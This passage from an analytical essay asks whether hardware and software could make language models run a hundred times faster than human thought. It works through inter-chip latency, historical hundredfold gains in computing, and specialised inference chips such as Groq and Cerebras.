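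He warned that the latency might increase as the work is spread across more chips, and Erdil's 2025 paper identifies this increase as the main reason the *k*² rule breaks down. Larger groups of chips take longer to exchange results. If they didn't, owners could keep quadrupling the speed each time they halved utilisation. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary by Epoch AI, which published Erdil's paper, adds that a common method for the exchange takes 30 microseconds on a machine with eight H100s, even if the chips share only a single byte. With 320 exchanges per token, that alone would limit a model to about 100 tokens per second.

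Links with more bandwidth would do little about this. Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth matters more than latency only for messages above about 10 megabytes, which would require a batch of 500 or more per GPU. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that designers focus on memory and connection latency rather than arithmetic. Better memory can also reduce communication, because a model that fits on fewer chips has fewer messages to send.

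Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), who work at Nvidia, calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* how fast models could run if the latency between chips were very low. They based their standard chip on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, but assumed that up to 16 chips could exchange results in 0.2 microseconds and larger groups in 1.5. Llama 3 70B then reaches 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128, though at 128 chips the exchanges still take roughly three quarters of the time. The much larger Llama 3 405B reaches 776 tokens per second, slightly below the 830 needed for a hundredfold speed-up over Steinhardt's human rate.

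They concluded that hardware can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. A hundredfold speed-up over thought in fully spelled-out sentences would need such changes too, because it requires 9,300 tokens per second.

Real GPUs take far longer to exchange data than Davies and colleagues assumed. Taneja and colleagues measured how long eight H200s take to exchange the small messages that a single user's request produces. Moving the data took about 2 microseconds with the better of two standard methods. The chips spent roughly another 2 to 3 microseconds confirming that the data was ready and that every chip had received it. The whole exchange took roughly 4 to 5 microseconds, more than twenty times the latency assumed for a group of that size.

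In their test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, one H200 needed 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight needed 1.43. Eight times the hardware therefore made the model only 1.9 times as fast. The exchanges took up 30 per cent of the time on eight chips. Removing them would have raised the speed by 43 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Some of those causes are in the software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one user with a model of this size used 27 per cent of its memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much cheaper GPU with slower memory, used 81 per cent. It attributes this to the many small programs that make up a forward pass. An ordinary processor has to start each one, and the H100 finishes them so quickly that starting them takes longer than running them. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by combining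 the whole pass into a single program, as Taneja and colleagues did in their tests.

They also shortened the exchanges. Each chip alternates between two storage areas, so it can write its next result before the others have finished reading the last one. The switch that connects the chips adds up the partial results as they pass through. Each chip fetches data without waiting for confirmation that it is ready, then checks it and repeats the exchange in the rare case that something was missing. Together these changes cut the time per exchange by up to 52 per cent and made the 8-billion-weight model 18.6 per cent faster. From a starting point of 1.43 milliseconds per token, this speed-up gives about 830 tokens per second on eight ordinary GPUs, a hundred times Steinhardt's human rate. But an 8-billion-weight model falls far short of human ability, and the gain was 13.1 per cent on the largest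 model they tested, which has 397 billion weights.

Llama 3 70B still falls short of the forecast 125 times human speed on such hardware. When only a few chips share the work, they can divide the matrices so that each layer needs two exchanges rather than four. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 160 exchanges for one token take 0.72 milliseconds, which leaves 0.24 milliseconds for reading the weights. Reading them that fast would take 87 H100s at full bandwidth, and 87 chips cannot exchange results as quickly as eight. If the improved method also halved the latency for large groups, the target would be much closer.

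### Depth, width and size

Adding layers slows a model down more than widening each layer, because chips can divide the work of a wide layer but must finish one layer before starting the next. Width adds no time in Steinhardt's formula, but it adds some in Erdil's, because more weights require more chips, which then take longer to exchange data. The shortest possible time per token in Erdil's formula grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only with the two-thirds power of the width.

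A developer can quadruple a model's weights by using four times as many layers, which makes each token take four times as long, or by making each layer twice as wide, which adds only about 60 per cent to the time. Developers who cared most about speed could therefore choose shallow, wide models, if these proved as capable. They can also do fewer steps in a row within each layer. Google's PaLM runs the attention and feedforward blocks in parallel, which can reduce the number of successive multiplications from four to two.

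In practice, developers make larger models both deeper and wider. Steinhardt and a colleague timed the Pythia family of small open models on one A100. He fitted a curve to the speeds and found that a model *k* times as large ran about *k*^0.6 times slower, so a model with ten times the weights ran at about a quarter of the speed. It would have run at a tenth of the speed if only the time to read the weights mattered, but the smallest models are slowed mainly by delays that don't depend on the number of weights.

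Erdil derived a slightly milder rule for models spread over many chips, in which the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. It fits Google's measurements of PaLM well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at best, and the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger versions based on the time for the smallest. His simple formula gives the following maximum speeds on H100s, with two bytes per weight.

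| Model | Weights | Maximum serial speed | Best number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 966 tokens per second | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 234 tokens per second | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 148 tokens per second | 42 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 86 tokens per second | 79 |

This matters to the forecast because nobody knows how large a model must be to think as well as a person. If it needs a hundred times as many weights as a model that already runs at 830 tokens per second, then by the square-root rule it would run at 83 tokens per second on the same kind of hardware. A mixture of experts slows down less as it grows, because generating a token for a single user requires only a fraction of its weights. Erdil estimated a higher maximum speed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, than for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion but uses all of them for every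 token.

In Erdil's formula, speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model about 26 per cent faster once the work is spread over the best number of chips. Storing each weight in half as many bytes has the same effect. Bandwidth matters more for long texts, because reading the KV cache then takes up more of the time. Accelerators that keep the weights in SRAM, fast memory on the chip itself, increase bandwidth by much more than a factor of two.

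### How far signals have to travel

Even with perfect electronics, a message cannot travel faster than light. Erdil objected on this basis to the chip engineer's machine with a separate circuit for every weight. Erdil's version of the machine covered two square kilometres, and light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. If each of 320 multiplications ended with a message sent one kilometre, travel alone would take about 1.1 milliseconds per token, limiting the machine to 940 tokens per second. That is still over a hundred times Steinhardt's human rate.

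The engineer's layout, with about 10,000 separate chips linked by optical fibre, would avoid most of these long trips because neighbouring layers can be close together. He calculated that light takes about 3.35 nanoseconds to pass through a metre of hollow fibre, so a short link adds almost no delay. He also said that the chips could keep their usual clock rate, with messages between distant parts taking more clock cycles. Erdil pointed out, correctly, that this makes little difference to the time per token, because a message spends the same time in transit however many cycles one counts.

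A machine for a model of GPT-3's size would also be much smaller than two square kilometres. By the figures in that discussion, its circuits would need about 310 square metres of silicon, which would fit in a square less than 18 metres across. Light crosses that distance in 60 nanoseconds, so even 400 crossings per token would take only 24 microseconds, allowing some 40,000 tokens per second.

On present GPUs, one step of an exchange between chips takes about a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, and the chips in one cabinet are at most a few metres apart, so nearly all of the delay comes from electronics and software. Anton, a supercomputer built for simulating molecules, has passed messages from one chip to the next in 50 nanoseconds. If GPUs could do the same and the other delays disappeared, Erdil's formula would give Llama 3 70B, at one byte per weight, a top speed of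 about 2,000 tokens per second on 120 chips. With present delays, the formula gives 310 tokens per second on 16 chips.

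## How often has computing gained a factor of a hundred, and from what?

One machine, Anton, already runs a long chain of dependent steps more than a hundred times as fast as ordinary computers. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed Anton, the supercomputer with the 50-nanosecond messages, to simulate how proteins move. At each step, a simulation calculates the forces on every atom and moves each atom a tiny distance. The next step starts from the new positions, so the steps, like tokens, have to come one after another. A step usually covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond of a protein's motion takes 400 billion steps.

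Shaw, Grossman and colleagues reported in *Anton 2* (2014) that the second version of the machine simulated 85 microseconds of motion per day for a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, 180 times as fast as any general-purpose machine. Simulating a millisecond of motion therefore took 12 days instead of almost six years. Each simulation step took about 2.5 microseconds, including the messages between 512 chips. The speed came from fixed circuits for calculating the forces between pairs of atoms and from a network designed for very short messages.

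Anton shows that specialized hardware can raise serial speed a hundredfold, but the problem suited it unusually well. Each chip handled only 46 atoms, whose data fit easily in the chip's own memory. A language model with 70 billion weights spread over the same 512 chips would put 137 million weights on each. The processors Anton was compared with had also not been designed for simulating molecules. Computing has seen several other gains of a hundredfold or more, which differ greatly in what improved and in how poor the starting point was.

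### Bitcoin and the accelerator wall

Bitcoin miners earn money by finding an input that a fixed scrambling function, SHA-256, turns into a result of a certain form. They have no better method than trying one input after another. They started with ordinary processors (CPUs), then moved to GPUs, then to FPGAs, which are chips that a buyer can rewire after manufacture, and finally to chips built only for mining.

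*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) compared these machines by guesses per second per square millimetre of silicon. The best dedicated chips made about 600,000 times as many as an AMD Athlon 64, an ordinary CPU. This is a gain in throughput. The guesses don't depend on each other, so a miner benefits from a chip that makes thousands at once even if each takes as long as before.

Part of any such gain comes from better transistors, which would have improved any chip. To separate this out, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much a chip should gain from its size, power supply, clock rate and manufacturing generation. They divided the actual gain by this estimate and credited the rest to specialisation, meaning better designs and programs for the same transistors.

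Among dedicated Bitcoin chips, performance per area rose 510-fold between about the end of 2012 and the middle of 2016. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307 and specialisation only 1.7, with no gain from specialisation in the last two years of that period. In a larger set of chips, the total gain was almost 600-fold, and specialisation contributed a factor of about 2. If dedicated chips improved 600-fold and ended up 600,000 times ahead of the CPU, the first of them must already have been roughly 1,000 times ahead. Most of the gain from specialisation therefore came once, when miners switched to a new kind of chip.

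Even the factor of 307 came partly from catching up with existing manufacturing technology. The first dedicated mining chips were made on cheap, outdated production lines with features of 130 nanometres. When mining became more competitive, designers went from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months, a change that had taken chip factories most of a decade. Makers of AI chips already buy the newest manufacturing they can get, so they can't gain speed by catching up in this way.

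Other kinds of chip show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Between 2006 and 2017, video-decoding chips became 64 times as fast and 34 times as energy-efficient, but the fastest had about 36 times as many transistors as the first. If the gains from transistors are excluded, the best decoders were slightly worse designs than the one from 2006. In tests with three popular video games, GPU frame rates rose four- to sixfold in six years. Over a longer series of GPU generations, they rose 13- to 16-fold, of which specialisation contributed a factor of 1 to 1.6.

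The exception was neural networks, which were new to chip designers. On FPGAs, one image-recognition network ran about 24 times as fast within roughly four years and another about nine times, with specialisation contributing up to a factor of six. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this contribution to level off too, because there are only so many ways to lay out a given computation on a given number of transistors. Once designers have found the good ones, further gains must come from more or better transistors. They called this limit the accelerator wall. In a post on SIGARCH's blog *Computer Architecture Today*, they pointed out that stable, popular and highly parallel computations are the best candidates for special chips, but are also the ones for which designers run out of ideas soonest.

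The projections assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nanometres. Under that assumption, Bitcoin chips could still become 2 to 20 times as fast, neural networks on FPGAs 2.1 to 3.4 times, and graphics on GPUs 1.4 to 2.5 times. Factories have since gone beyond 5 nanometres, so the limit is further away than projected. The assumption doesn't affect the record of what specialisation had contributed up to 2018.

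### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. It responded with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, which it designed, built and deployed within 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same period, on six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's demand.

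The TPU was on average 14.5 times as fast as the CPU when the six networks were weighted equally (by geometric mean), and 29 times as fast when they were weighted by use. By the same two measures, it was 13 and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Its performance per watt, excluding the host computer's power, was 41 to 83 times that of the CPU.

Developers of Google's most-used type of network required 99 per cent of requests to be answered within 7 milliseconds. Within that limit, the CPU could handle only 16 requests at a time and answered 5,482 per second, while the TPU handled 200 at a time and answered 225,000 per second. The TPU's throughput was 41 times higher, but each user waited about 7 milliseconds with either chip.

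Two of the six networks were recurrent, so they processed a sequence one item at a time. They were the most similar to a language model writing token by token, and they gained the least. One ran 3.5 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, and the other 1.2 times as fast. The TPU spent most of its time on both networks waiting for weights, because it read its memory at only 34 gigabytes per second, compared with 51 for the CPU and 160 for the GPU. In a simulation, Jouppi and colleagues found that four times the memory bandwidth would make such networks run three times as fast, while four times the clock rate would barely speed them up.

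The CPU baseline was also weaker than it had to be, because it calculated with 32-bit numbers while the TPU used 8-bit ones. When Google's engineers rewrote one network for 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's lead in performance per watt would have fallen to between 12 and 24 times. Dividing its lead in speed by 3.5 as well gives about 4 to 8 times.

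In 1995, long before Google's TPU, engineers put a custom chip into 25 workstations for speech recognition. These ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a standard workstation of the time. General-purpose processors were then improving so quickly that a lead of that size would have lasted less than ten years. Microsoft's FPGA-based system, a contemporary of the TPU, ran image networks only 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary server. Jouppi and colleagues themselves remarked that commercial products rarely differ by a factor of ten.

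### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Nvidia has the most impressive record in AI hardware. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), slides by its chief scientist Bill Dally, puts the K20X, a GPU from 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100, ten years later, at 4,000 trillion. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on the company's blog, splits this thousandfold gain into four parts.

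The largest part, a factor of 16, came from shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks it to about a sixteenth. Special instructions contributed a factor of 12.5, because a single command can now start a matrix multiplication instead of one multiplication. Better manufacturing contributed only 2.5. The last factor of 2 came from sparsity, which lets the chip skip half of the weights if developers have set those weights to zero.

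*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the series to the B200, a GPU with 5,000 times the peak rate of the K20X from 12 years earlier. The additional gain came mostly from 4-bit numbers and from joining two full-sized chips into one GPU. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the B200 must use about four times as much power as the K20X.

Dally attributes only a small factor to manufacturing, whereas Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that transistors accounted for most of the gains. Much of the difference comes from how the gains are counted. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, but none of Dally's four factors counts this increase separately, so they must already include its effect. With 11 times as many transistors and a clock about two and a half times as fast, one would expect a gain of roughly 28 times. That leaves a factor of about 35 for specialisation.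 This is far more than in any of the mature fields, which fits the observation that neural networks were still new to chip designers.

All these figures are peak rates of arithmetic, but the speed of a single chain of thought depends much more on how fast the GPU reads memory. The K20X could read 250 gigabytes per second and the H100 reads 3,350, which is 13 times as much. Shorter numbers speed up reading too, but only in proportion to their length. For a model with a billion weights, the K20X needs 16 milliseconds to read them at four bytes each, and the H100 needs 0.3 milliseconds at one byte each. On a single GPU, reading the weights therefore became about 54 times as fast, while arithmetic became a thousand times as fast. A B200 with 4-bit weights would take 0.06 milliseconds, at which point the fixed delays of a few microseconds for each multiplication and each exchange matter more than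 the time spent reading memory.

Under the right conditions, this gain exceeds a hundredfold in 12 years. Users have not seen it as speed because developers used it to run larger models, which need many GPUs and slow data exchanges between them. For Llama 3 70B on the best number of GPUs, speed rose by only 45 per cent over the last five years of that period.

### Chess, planning and matrix multiplication

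Better software can speed up a single task more directly than a chip that does more operations in parallel. If a program reaches the same answer in a hundredth of the steps, the user waits a hundredth of the time on the same computer.

Chess offers an unusually clean measurement because players' ratings (Elo points) can be compared over decades. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines how little computation a modern chess program needs to play like the machines of the 1990s. The program Stockfish 8 reaches about 3,400 points under tournament conditions. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke cut its computation to what a Pentium II could do in 1997, and it still reached about 3,000, a higher rating than any human's. He estimated that on a 486 processor sold in 1994, it would play at the level of Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He also estimated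 that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

Real processors from that time ran this program about half as fast as their instruction rates suggest, mainly because their memory was slower. This halves a gain of a hundredfold or more.

A different baseline makes the gain look thousands of times larger, though it is less meaningful than Hippke's. Deep Blue had 480 chips that could only play chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, calculated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of these chips did for a single position. Each chip handled up to 2.5 million positions per second, which is equivalent to 100 billion instructions per second, or 48 trillion for all 480 chips. A 486 at 100 megahertz executes at most about 100 million instructions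 per second, so by this count Stockfish needs almost 500,000 times less computation than Deep Blue did. But this count assumes a program that imitates Deep Blue's circuits instruction by instruction, and nobody would write a chess program for an ordinary computer that way.

Faster hardware could not have made up for the old software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse test, in which Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played Stockfish 13 on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. (That is a poor measurement, since a program that always loses could be a little too weak or hopelessly so.)

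Hippke guessed that future algorithms will get another two to three orders of magnitude out of today's hardware. He offered little support for this beyond the analogy with chess, and said he would like to see the test repeated on other problems. He also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical programs do. This weakens the analogy, since human-level AI will probably be a neural network.

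The 43-million-fold gain that the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported in production planning was for a single test problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. The new computers alone would have cut the time to 30 days, and the new algorithms alone to about 17 hours.

Computers contributed the smaller share of the gain. Between 1988 and 2003, ordinary processors became a thousand times as fast at a single task, a rate of a hundredfold every ten years, and programs written for the old processors ran faster on the new ones without any changes. As transistors shrank, engineers could raise the clock rate without using more power per chip. *Arch2030* (2016), a research agenda by computer scientists, dates the end of this trend to the mid-2000s. Most gains since then have come from performing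 more operations at once.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* how much of a computer's capacity an ordinary program can leave unused. They wrote a program to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, then improved it in stages.

| Version of the program | Time | Gain over the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Python, a convenient but slow language | 25,552 seconds | |
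| Java | 2,373 seconds | 10.8 times |
| C, a language closer to the machine | 543 seconds | 4.4 times |
| Work shared among all 18 cores | 69.8 seconds | 7.8 times |
| Matrices cut into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 18.4 times |
| Several numbers multiplied per instruction | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 times |
| Instructions chosen by hand for this processor | 0.41 seconds | 2.7 times |

The whole calculation went from seven hours to less than half a second, a gain of almost 63,000 times without any new hardware. The final version used about 40 per cent of the computer's peak arithmetic rate, so further programming could make the same calculation at most 2.5 times as fast on that machine. A company that spends billions on running language models already uses code that is better optimised than the version in the first row of this table.

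### Typical software

People remember the planning problem because its gain was so large, but two surveys give a better idea of what usually happens. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace looked at logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research (which includes production planning) and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Counted in orders of magnitude, this means that a decade in which hardware improved a hundredfold would have brought another factor of 10 to 100 from software. Most of the software gain came in small steps rather than in jumps.

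Grace also had to choose fields in which somebody had measured progress, and people measure progress mainly where they expect some. Sherry and Thompson avoided much of this problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by going through textbooks and research papers for 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one kind of problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that they changed what people could use them for. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent had improved at least as much as hardware over the same period.

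A forecaster who knew only that language models are a computing problem should therefore not assume a large gain from software. However, language models have already gained a good deal from it, as discussed in the section on software.

### The cases compared

| Case | Factor | Time taken | What improved | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton 2, against the best general-purpose machines | 180 | None (same date) | Serial speed | Custom circuits and network |
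| Bitcoin mining, CPU to best dedicated chip | 600,000 | About 7 years | Throughput per chip area | New kinds of chip, then transistors |
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips only | 510 | About 3.5 years | Throughput per chip area | Transistors |
| Speech-recognition workstations of 1995, against a standard one | 25 | None (same date) | Speed of running neural networks | Custom chip |
| Google's first TPU, against a CPU | 15 to 29 | None (same date) | Throughput at a fixed waiting time | Many small 8-bit multipliers |
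| The same comparison | 41 to 83 | None (same date) | Energy | As above |
| Nvidia GPUs, K20X to H100 | 1,000 | 10 years | Peak throughput | Shorter numbers, special instructions |
| Nvidia GPUs, K20X to B200 | 1,250 | 12 years | Energy | As above |
| Video decoding chips | 64 | 11 years | Throughput | Transistors |
| Game graphics on GPUs | 4 to 6 | 6 years | Frames per second | Transistors |
| Image networks on FPGAs | 9 to 24 | About 4 years | Throughput | Design and transistors |
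| Chess programs | 100 or more | About 20 years | Computation for equal play | Algorithms |
| Production planning | 43 million | 15 years | Time for one problem | Algorithms 43,000, processors 1,000 |
| Matrix multiplication | 63,000 | None (same machine) | Time for one problem | Rewriting a slow program |
| 113 families of algorithms | Little or nothing for half of them | Decades | Steps per problem | Algorithms |

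None of the rows gives the improvement in cost. Google kept its chip prices secret, so Jouppi and colleagues used power as a substitute, because power tends to rise and fall with the total cost of owning a machine.

Hundredfold gains are common in the table, but only one row shows new hardware that made a chain of dependent steps a hundred times as fast all at once. Production planning comes close, since its processors became a thousand times as fast over 15 years, but that kind of progress has ended. In most of the other hardware rows, the chip could split the work into independent pieces.

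The baselines matter just as much. Gains of a hundredfold or more usually come from moving a job from a general-purpose machine to a specialised one, rewriting an untuned program, or waiting a decade. Dedicated Bitcoin chips were specialised from the start and still gained 510-fold in less than four years, but they did so by catching up with modern manufacturing. Nvidia's series starts from a GPU with no features for neural networks. None of the cases here shows a hundredfold gain within a few years from a chip that was already built for its workload with up-to-date manufacturing, as the chips that run language models today are.

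The table also omits failures. A company that designs a special chip and finds it no better than next year's GPU rarely publishes a comparison, so even the smaller factors in the table are probably above average.

### How much is left?

Some writers on AI forecasting nevertheless expect a further gain of 10 to 1,000 times from chips made for a single application. In one version of the argument, good mathematical software outperforms average software by a factor of 1.5, GPUs outperform CPUs by 5 to 10, and TPUs outperform Google's earlier machines by 15 to 30. Multiplying these factors suggests that neural networks have already gained 100 to 400 times from chips that were not fully specialised. If AI takes over part of chip design, each new kind of model could have its own chip in less than a year.

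The multiplication counts part of the gain twice. Google measured its factor of 15 to 29 relative to the CPU, and the GPU in the same test was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as that CPU, so the factor of 5 to 10 should not be included separately. Multiplying 15 to 29 by the factor of 1.5 for software gives a total of about 22 to 44.

Supporters of this view concede that there is less room for improvement when the starting point is a GPU or TPU. Their better argument is that a chip wired to follow the steps of one program can do things that no programmable chip can. Bubble sort, for example, is a slow method that sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items. An ordinary processor needs up to half a million comparisons, one after another, to sort 1,000 items. A chip with a comparing circuit between each pair of neighbours needs only about 1,000 rounds of simultaneous comparisons.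 If the chip has 1,000 rows of these circuits and each list moves down one row per round, it finishes a new list every round.

The first of these changes cuts the waiting time by a factor of up to 500. The second raises throughput by another factor of 1,000, but each list still takes 1,000 rounds to pass through. A language model's layers also have to run one after another, and GPUs already do most of the work within a layer in parallel.

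Dally's slides show that designers could remove little more of the energy used in arithmetic. In an older generation of chips, fetching and decoding an instruction, along with its data, used about 30 picojoules, while the simplest useful calculation used 1.5. Specialised hardware could save so much energy because this overhead was twenty times the energy of the calculation. *Arch2030* puts the possible saving in energy per operation at up to 10,000 times compared with software on a general-purpose chip. The newer matrix instructions do so much work at once that the overhead is only 16 to 22 per cent of the energy used for the work itself. A chip with no instructions at all would therefore save less than a fifth of the total energy. Dally's employer sells programmable GPUs and so has an interest in making this point, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

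Using shorter numbers can't add much more speed either. They have already gone from 32 bits to 4, and they can't go below one. Two more halvings would make computation four times faster if each doubled the rate and models still worked at all with such coarse weights.

Chips can also gain energy efficiency by running more slowly. Nvidia's researchers built a small test chip for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that does 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, nearly five times as many as a B200 at about 1,000 watts. The test chip reaches this efficiency only at its lowest voltage, where it presumably runs at close to a tenth of its top speed, since its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. Dally expected a gain of about a factor of ten from the next steps in hardware, through better sparsity, better number formats and less movement of data. He expected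 another factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and more specialised models.

A custom chip still has the most to gain in data movement, because the recurrent networks run on the TPU and today's language models are both limited mainly by how fast the chip can load their weights. Among the historical cases, only Anton indicates how large that gain could be, and its data were tiny.

A custom chip also has to stay useful long enough to pay for itself. In July 2016, three types of network made up 95 per cent of the work on Google's TPUs. The transformer appeared the next year. The TPU could adapt because its designers had kept it flexible, but a chip wired for a 2016 recurrent network would soon have been obsolete.

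### Does software soon use up each generation of hardware?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on GPU programming and machine learning, doubts that large speed gains remain in either hardware or software. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an AI could improve itself by orders of magnitude within days or hours. Cannell argues that as a field of engineering matures, engineers can no longer improve everything at once and have to give up one advantage to gain another. He thinks chip manufacturing is close to that stage.

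Cannell's example for software is video games. Every few years, a new generation of hardware offered several times more computing power, and programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the code behind *Doom* and *Quake*, soon got close to the best it could do. Programmers reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago, and Cannell thinks no engineer will ever run a modern game engine on one. On this view, each hardware generation gives software some room to improve, and programmers use it up within a few years.

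The chess test is a problem for this account. Programmers had used the 486 for years without coming near what it could do, and if Hippke is right, they took about two decades to find a program that would have made it a match for Kasparov. A game engine may be a worse test than chess, because drawing a detailed picture takes a fairly obvious minimum of work, while nobody knows how little computation good chess or thinking requires.

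Cannell could answer that nobody could practically have developed the better chess program in 1994. Stockfish's developers improved it by playing huge numbers of test games on modern computers and keeping the changes that won. The old processor could run the program but lacked the capacity for the testing that produced it. AI developers, by contrast, have enormous amounts of hardware to search for better algorithms, so they may find them sooner than chess programmers did, which would leave fewer to find by the time a model reaches human level.

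His argument also concerns a much shorter period than the forecast of a hundredfold speed-up. He says new GPUs take months or years to arrive, which rules out a leap within a week. But several generations could arrive over five years, and Google needed only 15 months for its first TPU.

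## How much faster are chips built for running language models?

A GPU generating text for a single user spends almost all of its time reading weights from HBM or exchanging results with other GPUs. Specialised chips shorten these delays in three ways. Groq spreads a model's weights over hundreds of small chips that hold them in SRAM. Cerebras holds them in the SRAM of one chip the size of a dinner plate. Taalas builds them into the circuit, so the chip doesn't need to read them from memory.

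The last column of the table counts the chips that a model with a trillion weights would fill at one byte per weight, with no space left for a KV cache. (For Taalas, it assumes 8 billion weights per chip, as on its first product.)

| Chip | Memory for weights | Memory bandwidth | Time to read all of it | Chips for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, a GPU | 80 GB of HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds | 13 |
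| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB of SRAM | 80 TB/s | 3 microseconds | 4,300 |
| Nvidia's Groq 3 | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds | 23 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion weights in the wiring | None needed | None | 125 |

### Hundreds of chips on one timetable

Groq, whose founder had worked on Google's first TPU, tried to speed up both the reading of weights and the exchange of data between chips. Taneja and colleagues found that GPUs spend about half of each exchange confirming that the data is ready. Groq's software plans the whole computation beforehand, down to the clock cycle in which each number leaves one chip and reaches the next. The chips run in step, so they don't need this confirmation.

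Groq linked 576 chips to serve Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Together the chips hold 132 gigabytes, which is less than two bytes per weight even if none of that memory is used for the KV cache. Artificial Analysis measured 241 tokens per second on this service in early 2024. The fastest supplier using Nvidia chips reached about 150 that year with the similar Llama 3 70B, so Groq was about 1.6 times as fast.

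That is a small gain from 24 times the bandwidth per chip. At 241 tokens per second, each token takes about four milliseconds. Even if only one layer's chips read their weights at a time, reading takes a quarter of a millisecond. Most of the rest must go to arithmetic, passing results along a very long line of chips, and sharing the machine with other users.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leading staff in December 2025. The current version of Groq's chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia puts 256 of these chips in a rack, for a total of 128 gigabytes, and pairs the rack with ordinary GPUs. The GPUs handle attention, because their HBM has room for the KV cache, and the Groq chips handle the feedforward blocks. This division eases the memory shortage,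 but every token has to travel between the two kinds of chip in every layer.

### A chip the size of a wafer

Chip factories print many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras instead makes one large chip from each wafer. Its WSE-3 is a square about 21.5 centimetres wide with 900,000 small processors, or cores. Half of its area is SRAM, and each core has its own share beside it.

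A defect that would ruin an ordinary chip could ruin the entire wafer. Cerebras therefore builds 970,000 cores into each wafer, uses 900,000 of them, and adapts the top layers of wiring for each batch of wafers to bypass the defective cores. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer is usable. Each wafer draws about 25 kilowatts and needs a custom cooling system.

Llama 3 70B fills four wafers at two bytes per weight, and larger models need more. Cerebras gives each wafer a few consecutive layers. When a wafer finishes its layers, it sends the resulting list of numbers to the next wafer. In a wide model, with 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, the list is only 32 kilobytes. Because the list is so small, Cerebras can manage with links that Xie and colleagues consider the weakest part of the design. At 150 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes a fifth of a microsecond, plus the link's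 fixed delay. A model on 23 wafers needs about 23 such transfers per token, whereas eight GPUs sharing Llama 3 70B need at least 160 exchanges.

A single chain of thought uses only one wafer at a time. The owner has to send other users' tokens through the remaining wafers to keep them busy, so the design suits a moderate number of fast users better than a single user.

Memory bandwidth no longer sets the limit. Twenty-three wafers reading their whole memory one after another would take about 48 microseconds, which would allow 20,000 tokens per second. No large model on Cerebras hardware comes near that. One reason is that messages take time to cross the wafer. The cores form a grid roughly 950 on a side. If a message passes one core per clock cycle, at about a billion cycles per second, it crosses the grid in about a microsecond. A forward pass has hundreds of multiplications in a row, and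 after each one the cores have to send each other partial results to add up.

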